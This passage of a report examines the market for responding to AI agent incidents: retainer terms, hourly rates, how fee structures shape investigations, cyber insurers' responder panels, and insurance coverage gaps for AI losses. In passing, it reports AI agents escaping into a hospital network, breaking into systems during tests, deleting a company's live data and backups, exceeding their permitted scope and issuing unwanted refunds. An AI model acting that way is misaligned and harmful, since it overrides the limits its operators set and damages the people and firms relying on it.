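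Law firms advise on liability and reporting duties, and often direct the other specialists, but they cannot do the technical work. *Responding to AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises clients to preserve AI-related evidence and to rehearse containment and recovery. Law firms also sell legal defence if somebody sues, so they have a reason to think about a future trial while the AI agent is still running.

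Evaluators know most about model behaviour. In July 2026 METR set out what an outside investigation of an agent's misbehaviour would require. According to The Decoder, the requirements include the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts and interviews with staff. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though METR suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. This work is research, so a company that needs someone to revoke keys at 2 a.m. would need a different provider. METR also may not be a seller in the ordinary sense, since it lists incident investigations among the projects that its new funding will support.

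Evaluators may also investigate systems they have already worked with. METR published a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, about two weeks before agents running on that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluation gave METR useful knowledge of the model but also an earlier judgement to defend. Other evaluators run the tests in which incidents occur. Anthropic uses outside partners to create and help run some of its hacking tests. The three incidents it disclosed on July 30 began in a third party's test environment, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

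### How a retainer works

A company that cannot stop its AI agent from issuing refunds is in a poor position to negotiate. Every hour spent comparing offers costs it money, and the seller knows this. The two sides must also agree on confidentiality, liability and data access before work starts. With a retainer, they settle these terms before an incident, when neither is under pressure. Google Cloud's *Mandiant incident response services* promises a response within hours "rather than waiting on contract negotiations and scoping".

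Clients can settle terms before an incident without paying upfront. Mandiant's *Incident Response Retainer* (2021), from before Google bought the company, offered a version that fixed hourly rates and charged nothing until an incident. Clients could also buy a block of hours at a discount. The table compares these with other published terms.

| Seller | What the client buys | Promised first response | What happens to unspent hours or money |
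|---|---|---|---|
| LevelBlue | Tiers from $25,000 to over $150,000 | 4, 2 or 1 hours, by tier | Rolls over in full |
| Palo Alto Networks | Tiers from 250 to over 2,500 credits | 24, 8, 4 or 2 hours, by tier | Credits can also buy tests and advice |
| NCC Group | An annual fee plus a minimum number of hours | A phone call within 6, 3 or 1 hours, by tier | Converts to other services for a month after expiry |
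| Mandiant (2021) | Agreed rates only, or prepaid hours | 4 hours, or 2 with an upgrade | Converts to other consulting within the term |

A "response" may be only a phone call. NCC Group's *Service Module Retained Incident Response Services* (2024), a British security firm's standard contract, promises Gold-tier clients a call within an hour but remote work only within 12 hours. The shop's agent issued about eight refunds an hour during the bad weekend, so it could issue about another hundred during a 12-hour wait. Bronze clients get remote work on a best-endeavours basis, with no time limit.

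The contract also shows what a retainer may leave out:

- NCC Group need not start work until the client has paid, and the payment is non-refundable.
- The first one or two hours of triage are included. NCC Group then writes a proposal for the rest, so some scoping still takes place during the incident.
- Work outside that proposal, such as taking apart malicious software, can cost extra, though the client must hear about it first.
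- NCC Group does not guarantee that it will finish the job or recover any data, and it can charge anyway.
- It need not work on systems that use non-Western character sets. A shop whose agent answers customers in Japanese would want to change that clause.
- The client must cover claims that outsiders bring against NCC Group over its work, unless NCC Group broke the contract.
- NCC Group keeps the digital evidence for six months after its report, and longer for a fee.

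The response times in NCC Group's retainer lapse in "Exceptional Circumstances", when one large event affects most of the company's response clients. This exception matters for AI because thousands of companies may use the same hosted model, and a faulty update could send many of them to the same few responders at once. Clients could then lose the agreed response times when they most needed help.

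Under one clause, NCC Group may tell a software vendor about a critical vulnerability it finds, without identifying the client, if that would prevent harm to other users. A model's tendency to issue unwarranted refunds might not count as a vulnerability, so a buyer with an AI system could ask for wording that covers such behavior.

Unused hours are a common complaint. LevelBlue advises buyers to check that they can move money between services at each service's own rate. NCC Group instead exchanges hour for hour, whatever the other service normally costs, so a client may exchange an expensive emergency hour for an hour of a cheaper training course. LevelBlue's advice favours its own terms, but the client does lose value in such an exchange.

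### Prices

Government price lists are the best source for hourly rates. *Price List 8010B Cybersecurity Professional Services*, from North Carolina's state technology department (NCDIT), caps what public bodies can pay for "Security Incident Readiness and Response". The hourly cap is $485 to $540 for Accenture, $420 to $439 for Assura, $295 for Linea Solutions, $249 to $255 for Kyndryl and $150 for Arthur J. Gallagher. The exact figure usually depends on the buyer's size. *PNSG Service Rates* (2023), from the IT services company Presidio, lists an annual incident response retainer at $35,000 and senior security staff at $310 an hour.

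These are rates for ordinary security work, and private clients may pay more or less. CrowdStrike publishes no list prices for government buyers, according to Civic IQ, a firm that tracks public contracts. People who can investigate a model's behaviour are scarcer, and nobody has published a comparable rate for them.

In an invented example, a shop prepays $40,000 for 100 hours at $400 each, and the contract charges $500 for each additional hour. An incident that takes 260 hours adds $80,000, for a total of $120,000. Without prepaying, the shop would have paid $500 for every hour, or $130,000. In a year when it needed fewer than 80 hours, paying $500 an hour as needed would have been cheaper, unless the shop had a good use for the leftover hours. Prepaying therefore saves a modest amount in a bad year, and the agreed terms and promised response time may be worth more than that saving.

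### How the fee affects the search

Suppose the responder has spent 90 hours and shown that the refund tool misbehaved. It could write its report now or keep looking for scheduled scripts and forgotten keys. Its staff cost $250 an hour, which is also an invented figure. The table shows how more searching would change its profit.

| Fee | 10 more hours | 40 more hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly, at $500 | +$2,500 | +$10,000 |
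| Fixed price for the whole job | −$2,500 | −$10,000 |
| 100 prepaid hours; unspent hours lapse | −$2,500 | +$5,000 |
| 100 prepaid hours; the client would use any left over for other work | $0 | +$7,500 |

A responder paid by the hour earns more by investigating further, while a fixed fee gives it a reason to finish early. Prepaid hours create some of both incentives. If unused hours lapse, the responder gains by stopping before the prepaid hours run out, but once they have run out, it gains by continuing. Letting the client use leftover hours for other work removes most of the motive to stop early, which is a better argument for such terms than avoiding waste.

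The client's incentives are the opposite of the responder's. Forty more hours would cost the client $20,000 under the hourly contract, $15,000 under the prepaid ones and nothing under the fixed-price one. A client that pays by the hour may therefore end the search while the responder still wants to continue, and a client that fears what the search will find can give cost as its reason. An awkward investigation could easily end at hour 100 of a prepaid contract, when somebody at the client has to approve more money.

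Both sides can usually agree when a firm has finished rebuilding a hacked server, but the end of an AI investigation is harder to judge from outside. Responders rerun the agent to estimate how often it fails, and another 300 runs would always make the estimate a little more precise. One remedy is to agree in advance on the failure rate that the tests must rule out, and to price those tests separately from the open-ended search for a cause. Reputation also restrains a responder that wants repeat business, but less so when the client prefers a short report.

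### Two kinds of buyer

A buyer whose own AI misbehaved mainly needs an explanation of the agent's behaviour and some assurance that is credible to customers or regulators. OpenAI bought roughly this combination. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. Anthropic reports that it found a fourth in August, after it assembled transcripts to share with METR and discovered a set that the search had missed. Preparing the evidence exposed this gap before METR gave any opinion.

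A buyer hit by someone else's AI, like the hospital whose network an escaped agent entered, lacks the developer's logs and may want evidence for a claim against the operator. Hugging Face could hire forensic specialists, but those specialists could not rerun OpenAI's unreleased model. The Australian law firm Allens (2026) warns that any organisation with information useful to an agent could become a target, including of agents belonging to competitors, government agencies or strangers. A buyer hit this way mostly needs a conventional security responder, plus someone who knows what to request from the developer.

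A company can be both the victim of an attack and the source of harm to another company. If an attacker tricks a shop's AI agent into stealing from a supplier, the shop needs to investigate its own agent while the supplier investigates the shop. The same responder should not work for both, although a small market makes that tempting.

Named engagements by ordinary deployers are hard to find. The well-known ones involve AI developers and one of their victims, and may not be typical. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) reports security executives' view that the OpenAI and Anthropic cases may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test frontier hacking models. The executives still saw lessons for other businesses, but they sell security and have an incentive to say so.

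### How much demand there is

Surveys suggest that AI incidents are already common. The Paypers reports that the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Of these, 65% reported incidents related to AI agents in the previous 12 months, according to TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey* (2026). Token Security, which sells tools for controlling agents' identities and access, commissioned the survey.

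Of the 65% of organisations that had an incident, 61% reported exposed data, 43% disrupted operations and 35% financial loss. Financial loss therefore affected about 23% of the whole sample (0.35 × 0.65), and some of those losses were too small for anyone to hire an investigator to explain them.

In a second Alliance survey, commissioned by the vendor Zenity, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, according to BriefGlance's *AI Agent Security Lags, 53% of Firms Report Scope Violations*. That is 18 points lower than in the first survey. The wording may explain part of the gap, since "security incident involving an AI agent" is narrower than "AI agent-related incident", though the samples also differed. In Zenity's survey, 53% said an agent had exceeded its permitted scope, which is more than the share that reported an incident. Some respondents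 evidently did not count exceeding scope as an incident, although it might well be a control incident under the October US guidance.

The highest figure comes from ServiceNow, which sells software for managing business processes and AI agents. Its poll of cybersecurity leaders found that 88% of UK firms had experienced an "agent-related security incident" in the past year (Kelly, 2026, *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident" in the last year*). Only 36% said they could contain one within 24 hours. The second figure is better evidence of demand, because a firm that cannot contain an incident has a reason to pay someone who can.

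Another survey, by the fraud prevention company Arkose Labs, found that 97% of enterprise leaders expected a material incident involving autonomous systems within a year. Its definition of "material" included financial loss, customer impact, operational disruption and regulatory exposure, so an incident that affected only one customer could arguably count.

Broad definitions of an incident inflate these results partly because a firm with many agents needs only one incident to answer yes. Suppose each firm runs 100 agents, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of an incident in a year. About 63% of firms (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) would answer yes, even though about 99% of agents had no incident. If the definition also includes minor scope violations, each agent's chance rises, and almost every firm would answer yes.

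Public records show fewer incidents than the surveys suggest. Mawson (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database held only 30 incidents from 2022 to early October 2026. That is certainly an undercount. Mawson also reports that OpenAI alone disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The number of incidents serious enough to need an outside responder lies somewhere between the database and survey figures, and the surveys' headline results do not include how many firms hired one.

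### Public efforts to prepare responders

Some preparation is free. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, wrote its incident response guidebook in 2024 because it thought few organisations were ready for AI failures. Brennen lists nine topics that a company's policy should cover, including who makes decisions, how to reproduce and verify an incident, and how to reliably record who has handled the evidence. Another is when to watch a misbehaving system and when to intervene. Watching may reveal the cause, but it lets the harm continue. A company should not leave that choice to a responder who charges by the hour, since the responder earns more by watching longer. In-Q-Tel also runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI failure. A company might otherwise spend leftover retainer hours on this kind of exercise.

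The US government wants to equip existing response teams. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for adding AI to established incident response doctrine in the public and private sectors. In a passage quoted by Raunak and Cihon, the plan directs NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards, response frameworks and teams' technical capabilities take account of AI. The plan's example of a capability is the "fly-away kit", portable equipment that responders take to an emergency.

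This approach favours established security firms, which already have the teams and procedures. If a client runs an open-weight model on its own machines, a fly-away kit with tools for copying the weights, preserving memory and rerunning the agent in isolation could be very useful. The kit would do much less for a client that uses a hosted model, because the developer holds the server records and the model. In that case, a responder would get more from a named contact at each major developer and an agreed procedure for requesting records urgently.

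## How cyber insurers choose, pay and supervise responders

A company with cyber insurance seldom compares responders itself, because its insurer has already done so. Cyber policies cover losses from break-ins and data theft, including lost income, legal claims and responders' fees. US insurers had about 4.37 million policies in force in 2024 and received nearly 50,000 claims, according to the *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators.

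When an insurer pays the bill, its client has little reason to look for a good price. *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) examines how insurers deal with this problem. It starts from the economist Ronald Coase's observation that the buyer of a service must not only pay for it but also find a supplier, negotiate terms and check the work. These extra tasks are unusually hard for a company under attack, whereas an insurer can search and bargain once, in calm conditions, for all its customers.

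### From the hotline to the bill

Suppose an intruder takes over the online shop's email accounts. Under its insurance policy, the shop is supposed to call a hotline, and in the US an outside law firm usually answers. The lawyer asks what has happened and recommends a forensic firm from the insurer's panel. Often the lawyer, rather than the shop, hires that firm, mainly to keep the firm's findings from the shop's opponents in court.

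The contract takes little time because the insurer agreed the firm's rates when it built the panel, and the lawyer and the firm have worked together often enough to have a template. The shop only has to supply details such as how many sites and machines it has. The insurer approves the resulting statement of work, or lets the hotline operator approve it. During the investigation, the firm reports to the lawyer, who keeps the insurer informed, mostly orally.

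Insurers differ in who takes a client's first call. Cowbell's *Incident Response Panel* (2025) directs clients to the insurer's own staff, who choose the experts. CNA's *Cyber Vendors* lists law firms with their own hotlines.

A client that prefers a responder it already knows needs to tell its insurer early. Chubb's *How to request a non-panel cyber incident response service provider* requires the firm to be named on the policy before any incident. Claims staff told Woods and Böhme that most disputes began when a client had hired a firm from outside the panel, and were usually about the bill. A company that wants a model-behaviour specialist to handle incidents with its AI agent should therefore name one when it buys the policy.

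Even a client that stays on the panel may not get the firm it expected. Famous responders have limited capacity and avoid routine cases, so most clients end up with a cheaper, less well-known firm. Woods and Böhme heard this called "bait-and-switch". They also give the kinder explanation that firms are good at different things and the hotline matches each incident to a suitable firm.

### The evidence for this account

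Woods and Böhme interviewed 29 people: 13 technical practitioners, 10 insurance professionals, 5 lawyers and a recruiter. They also collected the panels that 24 insurers had published, which contained 480 listings of 151 distinct firms. They drafted 12 general statements about the market from this material, then asked practitioners in a live video workshop to contradict them.

The workshop had 61 viewers, 17 of whom wrote in the chat. Viewers persuaded the researchers to drop the statement that clients often replace their technical firm halfway through an investigation. They explained that replacement is rare and that a firm that performs badly loses future work instead.

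This check was useful but not strong. Anyone could watch under a pseudonym, so the researchers did not know how much experience the viewers had. They assumed that the 22% who watched from the researchers' country were colleagues. If no viewer disputed a statement, it may have been true, or nobody able to correct it may have been watching. The published panels are also an imperfect guide to who gets the work. SpearTip, for example, reported handling more than a thousand insurance claims but appeared on only one of the 24 panels.

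### How insurers keep responders in line

Woods and Böhme call the system a private ordering, the economist Oliver Williamson's term for rules that private parties make and enforce among themselves without going to court. Insurers stop sending cases to a disappointing responder and seldom sue it. The threat of losing cases is serious because a place on a panel can take a long time to win. One responder gave up after exchanging documents with an insurer for over a year.

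Responders typically accept about 30% less than their market rate in return for a steady supply of cases. In the earlier invented example of the shop's retainer, the responder charges $500 an hour and its staff cost $250. The discount would cut the fee to $350 and the margin from $250 to $100. A responder with that margin has to work faster or earn money in some other way.

Many responders earn money by selling security products to the victim. They often install monitoring software for the investigation, and the client can keep it afterwards at its own expense. Three interviewees said more than half of clients do. One responder arranged with a software maker to keep whatever the client paid above a fixed price. Some firms may accept a loss on the investigation to get the sale. Lawyers told the researchers that these sales were unprofessional, while security practitioners tend to feel a duty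 to leave the client better protected. Insurers are generally unwilling to pay for such improvements, so without a sale the weakness might remain.

Competition from former employees also keeps fees down. A forensic consultancy needs little besides skilled people, so staff can leave, found a rival and offer a lower price. Several of the newer firms on the panels began this way or hired their chief executive from an older firm. A workshop participant claimed that one firm had lost 46% of its staff to competitors. These departures mean that no technical firm can rely on staying dominant, and they give each firm less reason to pay for training.

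Low fees could reduce quality. Woods and Böhme give a simple example in which a careful investigation costs $500 an hour and a shallow one $250, and the insurer can't tell them apart. In a single transaction, the responder does the shallow work whatever it is paid, so a rational insurer offers only $250. In practice, insurers find it hard to judge the work because they rely on a lawyer's account of it. One insurer told the researchers that it received a forensic report in fewer than 10% of its claims.

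Practitioners at the workshop disagreed that the system was bad for clients. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) quotes one who called it a "HUGE benefit" that everyone on a panel can work together, with contracts and rates already settled. Another thought that good customer service mattered more in most cyber claims than a very elite technical team. A more recent account in Insurance Times supports them on speed. A policyholder said that it got back online within 72 hours with the insurer's team, and that contracting for the same help alone would have taken weeks or months. This was one satisfied customer in a discussion that promoted cyber insurance, but the claim about contracting is believable.

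The reply is convincing for routine incidents at companies with no response plan, which have the most to gain from a ready-made team. It does not answer the worry about shallow investigations, since a team can cooperate smoothly and still miss the cause. Help through the hotline also starts late. In slides for their 2023 study, Woods and colleagues contrast the hotline with the conventional model, in which planning and monitoring come before the incident. Under the hotline model, the first step after detection is to hire a responder, who must then work with whatever records the client kept.

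### How concentrated panels are

In April 2022, Woods and colleagues counted the panel listings again. Four law firms, 6% of those on the panels, held 38% of law firms' relationships with insurers. The table shows the five leading firms of each kind in 2022.

| Firm | Kind | Panels in 2020 | Panels in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullen Coughlin | Law | 19 | 20 |
| BakerHostetler | Law | 14 | 15 |
| McDonald Hopkins | Law | 12 | 14 |
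| Lewis Brisbois | Law | 12 | 13 |
| Wilson Elser | Law | 8 | 7 |
| Charles River | Technical | 16 | 17 |
| Kroll | Technical | 14 | 17 |
| Kivu | Technical | 17 | 16 |
| Ankura | Technical | 15 | 16 |
| Stroz Friedberg | Technical | 13 | 16 |

Technical work is more evenly spread than legal work. Excluding firms with a single listing, the top four law firms had 52% of the legal listings in 2022, while the top four technical firms had 34% of the technical ones. Concentration also matters more among law firms, because they often run the hotline and recommend the other responders. A forensic firm that annoys one leading law firm could lose cases from many insurers.

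A small group still seems to dominate more recent panels, though its membership has changed somewhat. Mullen Coughlin appears on the lists of Cowbell, Coalition, Markel (2025) and Brit. Three law firms that had at most two listings in 2022 now appear on several lists: Constangy (Cowbell, Coalition and CNA), Cipriani & Werner (Cowbell, Coalition and Brit) and Pierson Ferdinand (Cowbell, Markel and CNA). Without a new count, these few lists cannot show whether the leaders' overall share has changed.

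Several technical firms have also kept their places on insurers' panels. Ascot's *Pre-Approved Post-Breach Response Provider Panel* (2024) includes Kroll, Kivu, Ankura and CrowdStrike. Kroll advertises that it is on more than 50 panels. Unit 42, the response arm of Palo Alto Networks, describes itself as a preferred provider on more than 70, according to Bolivar's *AXA XL just bought the vendor half of every cyber panel* (2026). Both figures are self-reported and global, so they are not comparable with the US count.

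Some larger clients may be moving away from incident response arranged by their insurers. *In-house cyber responses 'creating competency gaps'* describes a report in which Crawford & Company, a claims manager, found more corporations handling incidents themselves. Crawford warns that these companies discover gaps in their skills only once an incident occurs, though its own income comes from claims that insurers manage.

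Responders can learn more when a few firms handle most cases. Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported handling 150 cases a month, and its founder says this volume lets it track which gangs keep their promises. Similarly, a responder that handled many claims about one AI model might notice a fault that no single client could recognise.

### Insurers that own responders

An insurer can avoid much of the cost of finding and supervising a responder by owning one. Beazley, a London insurer, set up the response firm Lodestone in 2017. Zurich completed its £8.1 billion purchase of Beazley on October 1, 2026 (Howard, 2026, *Zurich Insurance Completes Acquisition of Beazley, Names New Beazley CEO*). Insurance brokers have also acquired responders. Aon, for example, bought Stroz Friedberg in 2016.

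The clearest recent case of an insurer buying a responder is S-RM, a consultancy that investigates cyber incidents in many countries. On August 6, 2026, the insurer AXA XL, which already held about 49% of S-RM, announced an agreement to buy the rest (AXA XL, 2026). The companies expected to complete the deal at the end of September if regulators approved, according to Revista Mercado's *AXA XL acordó comprar el total de S-RM*.

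S-RM also works for AXA XL's competitors, including Cowbell, whose October 2025 panel lists it. Bolivar points out that nobody has said whether S-RM will keep working for these insurers, or whether they will treat it differently once a competitor owns it. They have reason to be careful, because a responder learns where a client's security is weak and how much its claim is likely to cost, which would help a competing insurer set its prices. If they drop S-RM, their clients will have one fewer experienced firm to call.

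An insurer that owns a responder can see its work directly, which could make its quality easier to judge. In *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2026), the Geneva Association, which represents insurers, makes a broader case for their involvement. It argues that a security vendor's warranty covers only the failure of its own product, whereas a cyber insurer wants to minimise all of a victim's losses, including damage to third parties.

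That is true only of losses the policy covers, and only up to its limit. Suppose the shop has $1 million of cover and has already lost $1.2 million. Another week of investigation might spare the shop's customers a great deal of trouble without saving the insurer any money. Findings about the client's own conduct are also delicate, because an insurer could use them to deny a claim. Woods and Böhme describe responders as acting in the policyholder's interest, so that insurers do not use what responders learn in this way. A client may trust that custom less when the same company owns the investigator and the claims department.

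Leader's Edge (2025) reports that regulatory concerns about competition and discrimination, along with unclear rules, have held back the bundling of insurance with security tools. In life insurance, regulators had earlier feared that bundling could hide the real price of a policy. A response service from the insurer's own subsidiary could raise similar concerns.

### Whether AI response will follow the same path

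*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers can copy much of this system for AI agents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from the growth of AI insurance, but the proposal is specific enough to test. Insurers would set up panels of technical responders who specialise in AI, alongside the lawyers and public relations firms they already use. Trout and colleagues accept that these existing advisers cannot stop an agent that is leaking data or making unauthorised decisions, and they describe the skills needed to do so as nascent.

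The cyber insurance system depends on frequent claims, standard tasks, some way to compare quality, and responders who can access the evidence. AI incidents meet these conditions unevenly.

The threat of losing an insurer's work deters a responder more when the insurer sends it many cases. Suppose an insurer pays $600 an hour for a 100-hour investigation, and careful work costs the responder $500 an hour while shallow work costs $250. The responder saves $25,000 by doing one investigation shallowly. If the insurer sends it 40 cases a year and would drop it for a year after catching it, the responder risks losing $400,000 in profit from careful work, so shallow work is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below about 6%. With four cases a year, it is worthwhile whenever that chance is below about 63%.

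AI claims probably do not yet come often enough for this to work by itself. Surveys find that AI incidents are common, but Trout and colleagues describe data on their cost as scarce, though growing quickly. In the meantime, discipline from the cyber market could carry over to AI claims, because an established firm that handled one badly would risk losing ordinary cases from the same insurer. An AI evaluator with no other insurance work would risk only its reputation. Insurers therefore have a reason to send AI cases to the firms they already use, even when those firms know less about models. Some of these firms already advertise for AI work. The insurer AEGIS, for example, lists Ankura on its panel as having a "Cybersecurity, Privacy, and AI Practice".

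Many claims may also arrive at once, because three developers' models account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers' panels share the same leading responders, so their combined capacity is smaller than it appears from the lists.

Insurers can fix prices and reuse contracts when tasks are standard. A typical email break-in involves Microsoft's Office 365, and some firms investigate it for a set fee. AI agents vary more, since each company connects its own tools, data and instructions. The investigation that Trout and colleagues propose is hard to reduce to a checklist, because investigators would look for causes in the system's design and training, in the conditions it met, and in the agent's own errors of observation, reasoning or action.

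Few clients are prepared either. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 64% of the more than 1,800 security professionals surveyed by ISACA, a professional association, had never rehearsed an AI incident. In the same survey, 48% said that their organisation had no plan for one or that they did not know whether it had. These habits could change fairly quickly, and heavy reliance on three developers might help, because responders could learn the same few models and record formats. The early steps, such as revoking keys and restoring data, are already fairly standard, so an insurer could agree a fixed price for containment and treat the search for a cause as separate work.

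Cyber insurers already find it hard to compare the quality of responders, and AI agents make this harder because a poor repair may go unnoticed for months. If insurers cannot judge quality, they will tend to choose on price, and the 30% discount could do more harm than it does now. Trout and colleagues suggest making a structured forensic report a condition of settling major claims. This would help insurers compare responders, but many breach attorneys advise against written reports. Insurers could also require the responder to rerun the repaired agent a set number of times and report how often it failed.

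Access to evidence is the condition that AI cases most often fail to meet. Most of the work on cyber panels goes to consultancies that had no connection with the client's systems before the incident. They can investigate because the client controls most of its own machines and can give them access. Woods and Böhme describe an exception that resembles the situation with AI. A responder had released a free tool that used an undocumented interface to investigate Office 365 accounts. Microsoft then restricted the interface, and every firm that depended on it had to find slower methods. The developer of a hosted AI model always has this kind of control over part of the evidence.

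No responder on an insurer's panel could require the developer to open its records, so adding more responders would not solve this. An insurer might do better by negotiating with developers on behalf of all its policyholders, as it now does with responders. Trout and colleagues propose partnerships in which developers tell insurers which model version a client uses, which tools its agent calls and how often safety filters block its requests. The information is meant for pricing and monitoring, but an investigator would need much of it too. Developers have a reason to hesitate, because an insurer that pays a claim can often try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, possibly the developer. Studying a model's internal workings would also put trade secrets and security at risk.

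The panel model therefore suits some AI incidents much better than others. Deployers like the shop may eventually be numerous enough to produce frequent, fairly similar claims, but their responders will lack the developer's records. A developer whose agent escapes has all the records, but such cases are too rare and unusual for a panel to discipline responders. The hospital that the agent enters is in the most familiar position. Its cyber insurer can send a panel firm to remove the intruder as usual, though that firm still depends on the developer for the agent's logs.

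## AI insurance and the decision to stop a system

An insurer's panel is useful to a company only if the company's policy covers the incident. A company whose AI agent has misbehaved may hold several policies that insurers wrote without AI in mind, and it may not learn which will pay until it makes a claim. If none covers income lost during a shutdown, the company has less reason to switch the agent off.

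### Which policies might pay

Most business insurance is one of two kinds. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as lost income and the cost of forensics. Liability cover pays for claims that others bring against the policyholder.

| Policy | What usually has to happen | What it might pay after an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A security failure or, in some policies, an outage | Forensics, lawyers, data recovery and lost income, plus some liability |
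| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | A customer claims that the company's product or service failed | Legal defence and compensation |
| Commercial general liability | Injury, damage to someone's property, or harms such as defamation | Legal defence and compensation |
| Directors and officers (D&O) | Someone sues the company's leaders, for example for overstating what its AI can do | Legal defence and settlements |
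| Crime | Theft or fraud, such as a payment prompted by a fake video call | The stolen money |

Cyber insurance is the only policy discussed here that routinely pays for an incident responder. Covington's *How Insurance Policies Can Cover Generative AI Risks* (2023) suggests that cyber or technology errors and omissions (E&O) cover may be the best fit when somebody hacks an AI system or compromises its data. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) goes further, suggesting that cyber or property cover may pay for income lost when, for example, an AI logistics platform fails. Both law firms advise policyholders, so they have reason to read policies broadly.

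The online shop's 400 unwanted refunds do not fit well in any row. The shop lost its own money, so no outsider has a claim against it, and nobody broke in or committed fraud. *Old Policies for New Technology*, from a third law firm, Ropes & Gray, describes a similar gap. Some AI losses are not cyber incidents and may be covered by technology E&O, general liability or no policy, depending on wording that predates the technology.

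### When there is no attacker

The PocketOS agent took nine seconds to delete the company's live data and its backups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The most recent surviving copy was three months old. If a ransomware gang had done similar damage, a cyber policy would normally have paid for forensics, recovery and lost income. But the agent used a valid access token and there was no intruder, so the event may not have met the policy's definition of a security failure.

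PocketOS could argue that the access was unauthorised, because nobody had given the agent that token for that job. An insurer could answer that the token worked as designed and that the agent was the policyholder's own tool. The result would depend on how the policy defines unauthorised access. Even prompt injection, which involves an attacker, is open to dispute. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of contested wording, because an attacker who plants text for an agent to read may never have entered a computer system.

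Some cyber policies cover accidental outages as well as intrusions, so the magazine's opinion piece is too broad when it says that cyber wording assumes an intruder. Outage cover might help a company whose agent has broken something. It is less likely to help an owner that switches off a working agent as a precaution, because there has been no break-in or breakdown. Some policies pay for a voluntary shutdown, but normally one that limits a security failure.

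Many cyber insurers have added endorsements (policy amendments) that mention AI favourably. The magazine describes wording under which a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. PocketOS would gain little from that wording, since it would still have to show a security failure. Limits can also be low, and in the magazine's example a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

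These triggers give the responder's findings a direct financial effect. On the first day nobody knows whether an attacker was involved, and the insurer may approve a panel firm on the assumption that one was. If the firm then reports that the agent acted alone, its client could lose its cover for the investigation. A company already had reason to prefer blaming an outside attacker, and a cyber policy can add a large financial incentive.

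### What the new exclusions remove

Until recently, most policies neither included nor excluded AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports an estimate by Trout and colleagues that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when insurers found they were covering hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding those losses from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

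The same split began for AI in late 2025, when W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion applies to claims over the use or development of AI and over a company's AI policies and procedures. The US agencies want executives to decide personally whether to restart a project after an incident. If shareholders sued over a decision to restart, a D&O policy with this exclusion might not pay for the executive's defence.

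In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another, also titled *Exclusion* (2025), applies to products and completed work. All three exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, defined as any machine-learning system that has learned from data and can produce content or answers, such as text, images or code.

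This wording is broad. The definition depends on what a system can do, so it would cover a language model that opens a warehouse door onto a worker, even though no text it wrote caused the injury. US courts have also often read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal connection. The forms do not specify whose AI must be involved, either. If another company's escaped agent disabled a hospital's lifts and hurt a visitor, the visitor might sue the hospital, and the hospital's insurer could invoke the exclusion even though the hospital ran no AI.

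Nobody knows how many policyholders these forms affect. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force by August, but that is not a count of policies. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms he had helped to write. He defended the forms by arguing that underwriters who cannot exclude a new risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have chosen to cover AI explicitly, while US insurers remain focused on exclusions.

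General liability policies never paid for incident response, so the ISO exclusions have little effect on a responder's budget. They matter more to affected parties, because a deployer without cover has to pay compensation from its own funds, and a small deployer may not have enough.

### What dedicated AI policies pay for

Several specialists now sell cover that names AI failures. The table shows what they advertise, which may differ from what their contracts say.

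| Seller | Advertised limit | What the cover is for | Link to safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | $25 million | Claims over model errors, harmful outputs, agents' actions, data leaks and property damage; defence costs and insurable fines under AI regulations | Includes certification of the AI system |
| Testudo | $9.25 million | Claims over AI outputs, including legal costs and damages | Not stated in the announcement |
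| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | $50 million | Liability of AI vendors and their customers when an agent fails | Price and availability depend on an audit |

Armilla's entry comes from FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026). Testudo's comes from Atrium, one of the insurers behind Testudo's policies. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* gives AIUC's limit, and Reinsurance News explains the link to audits.

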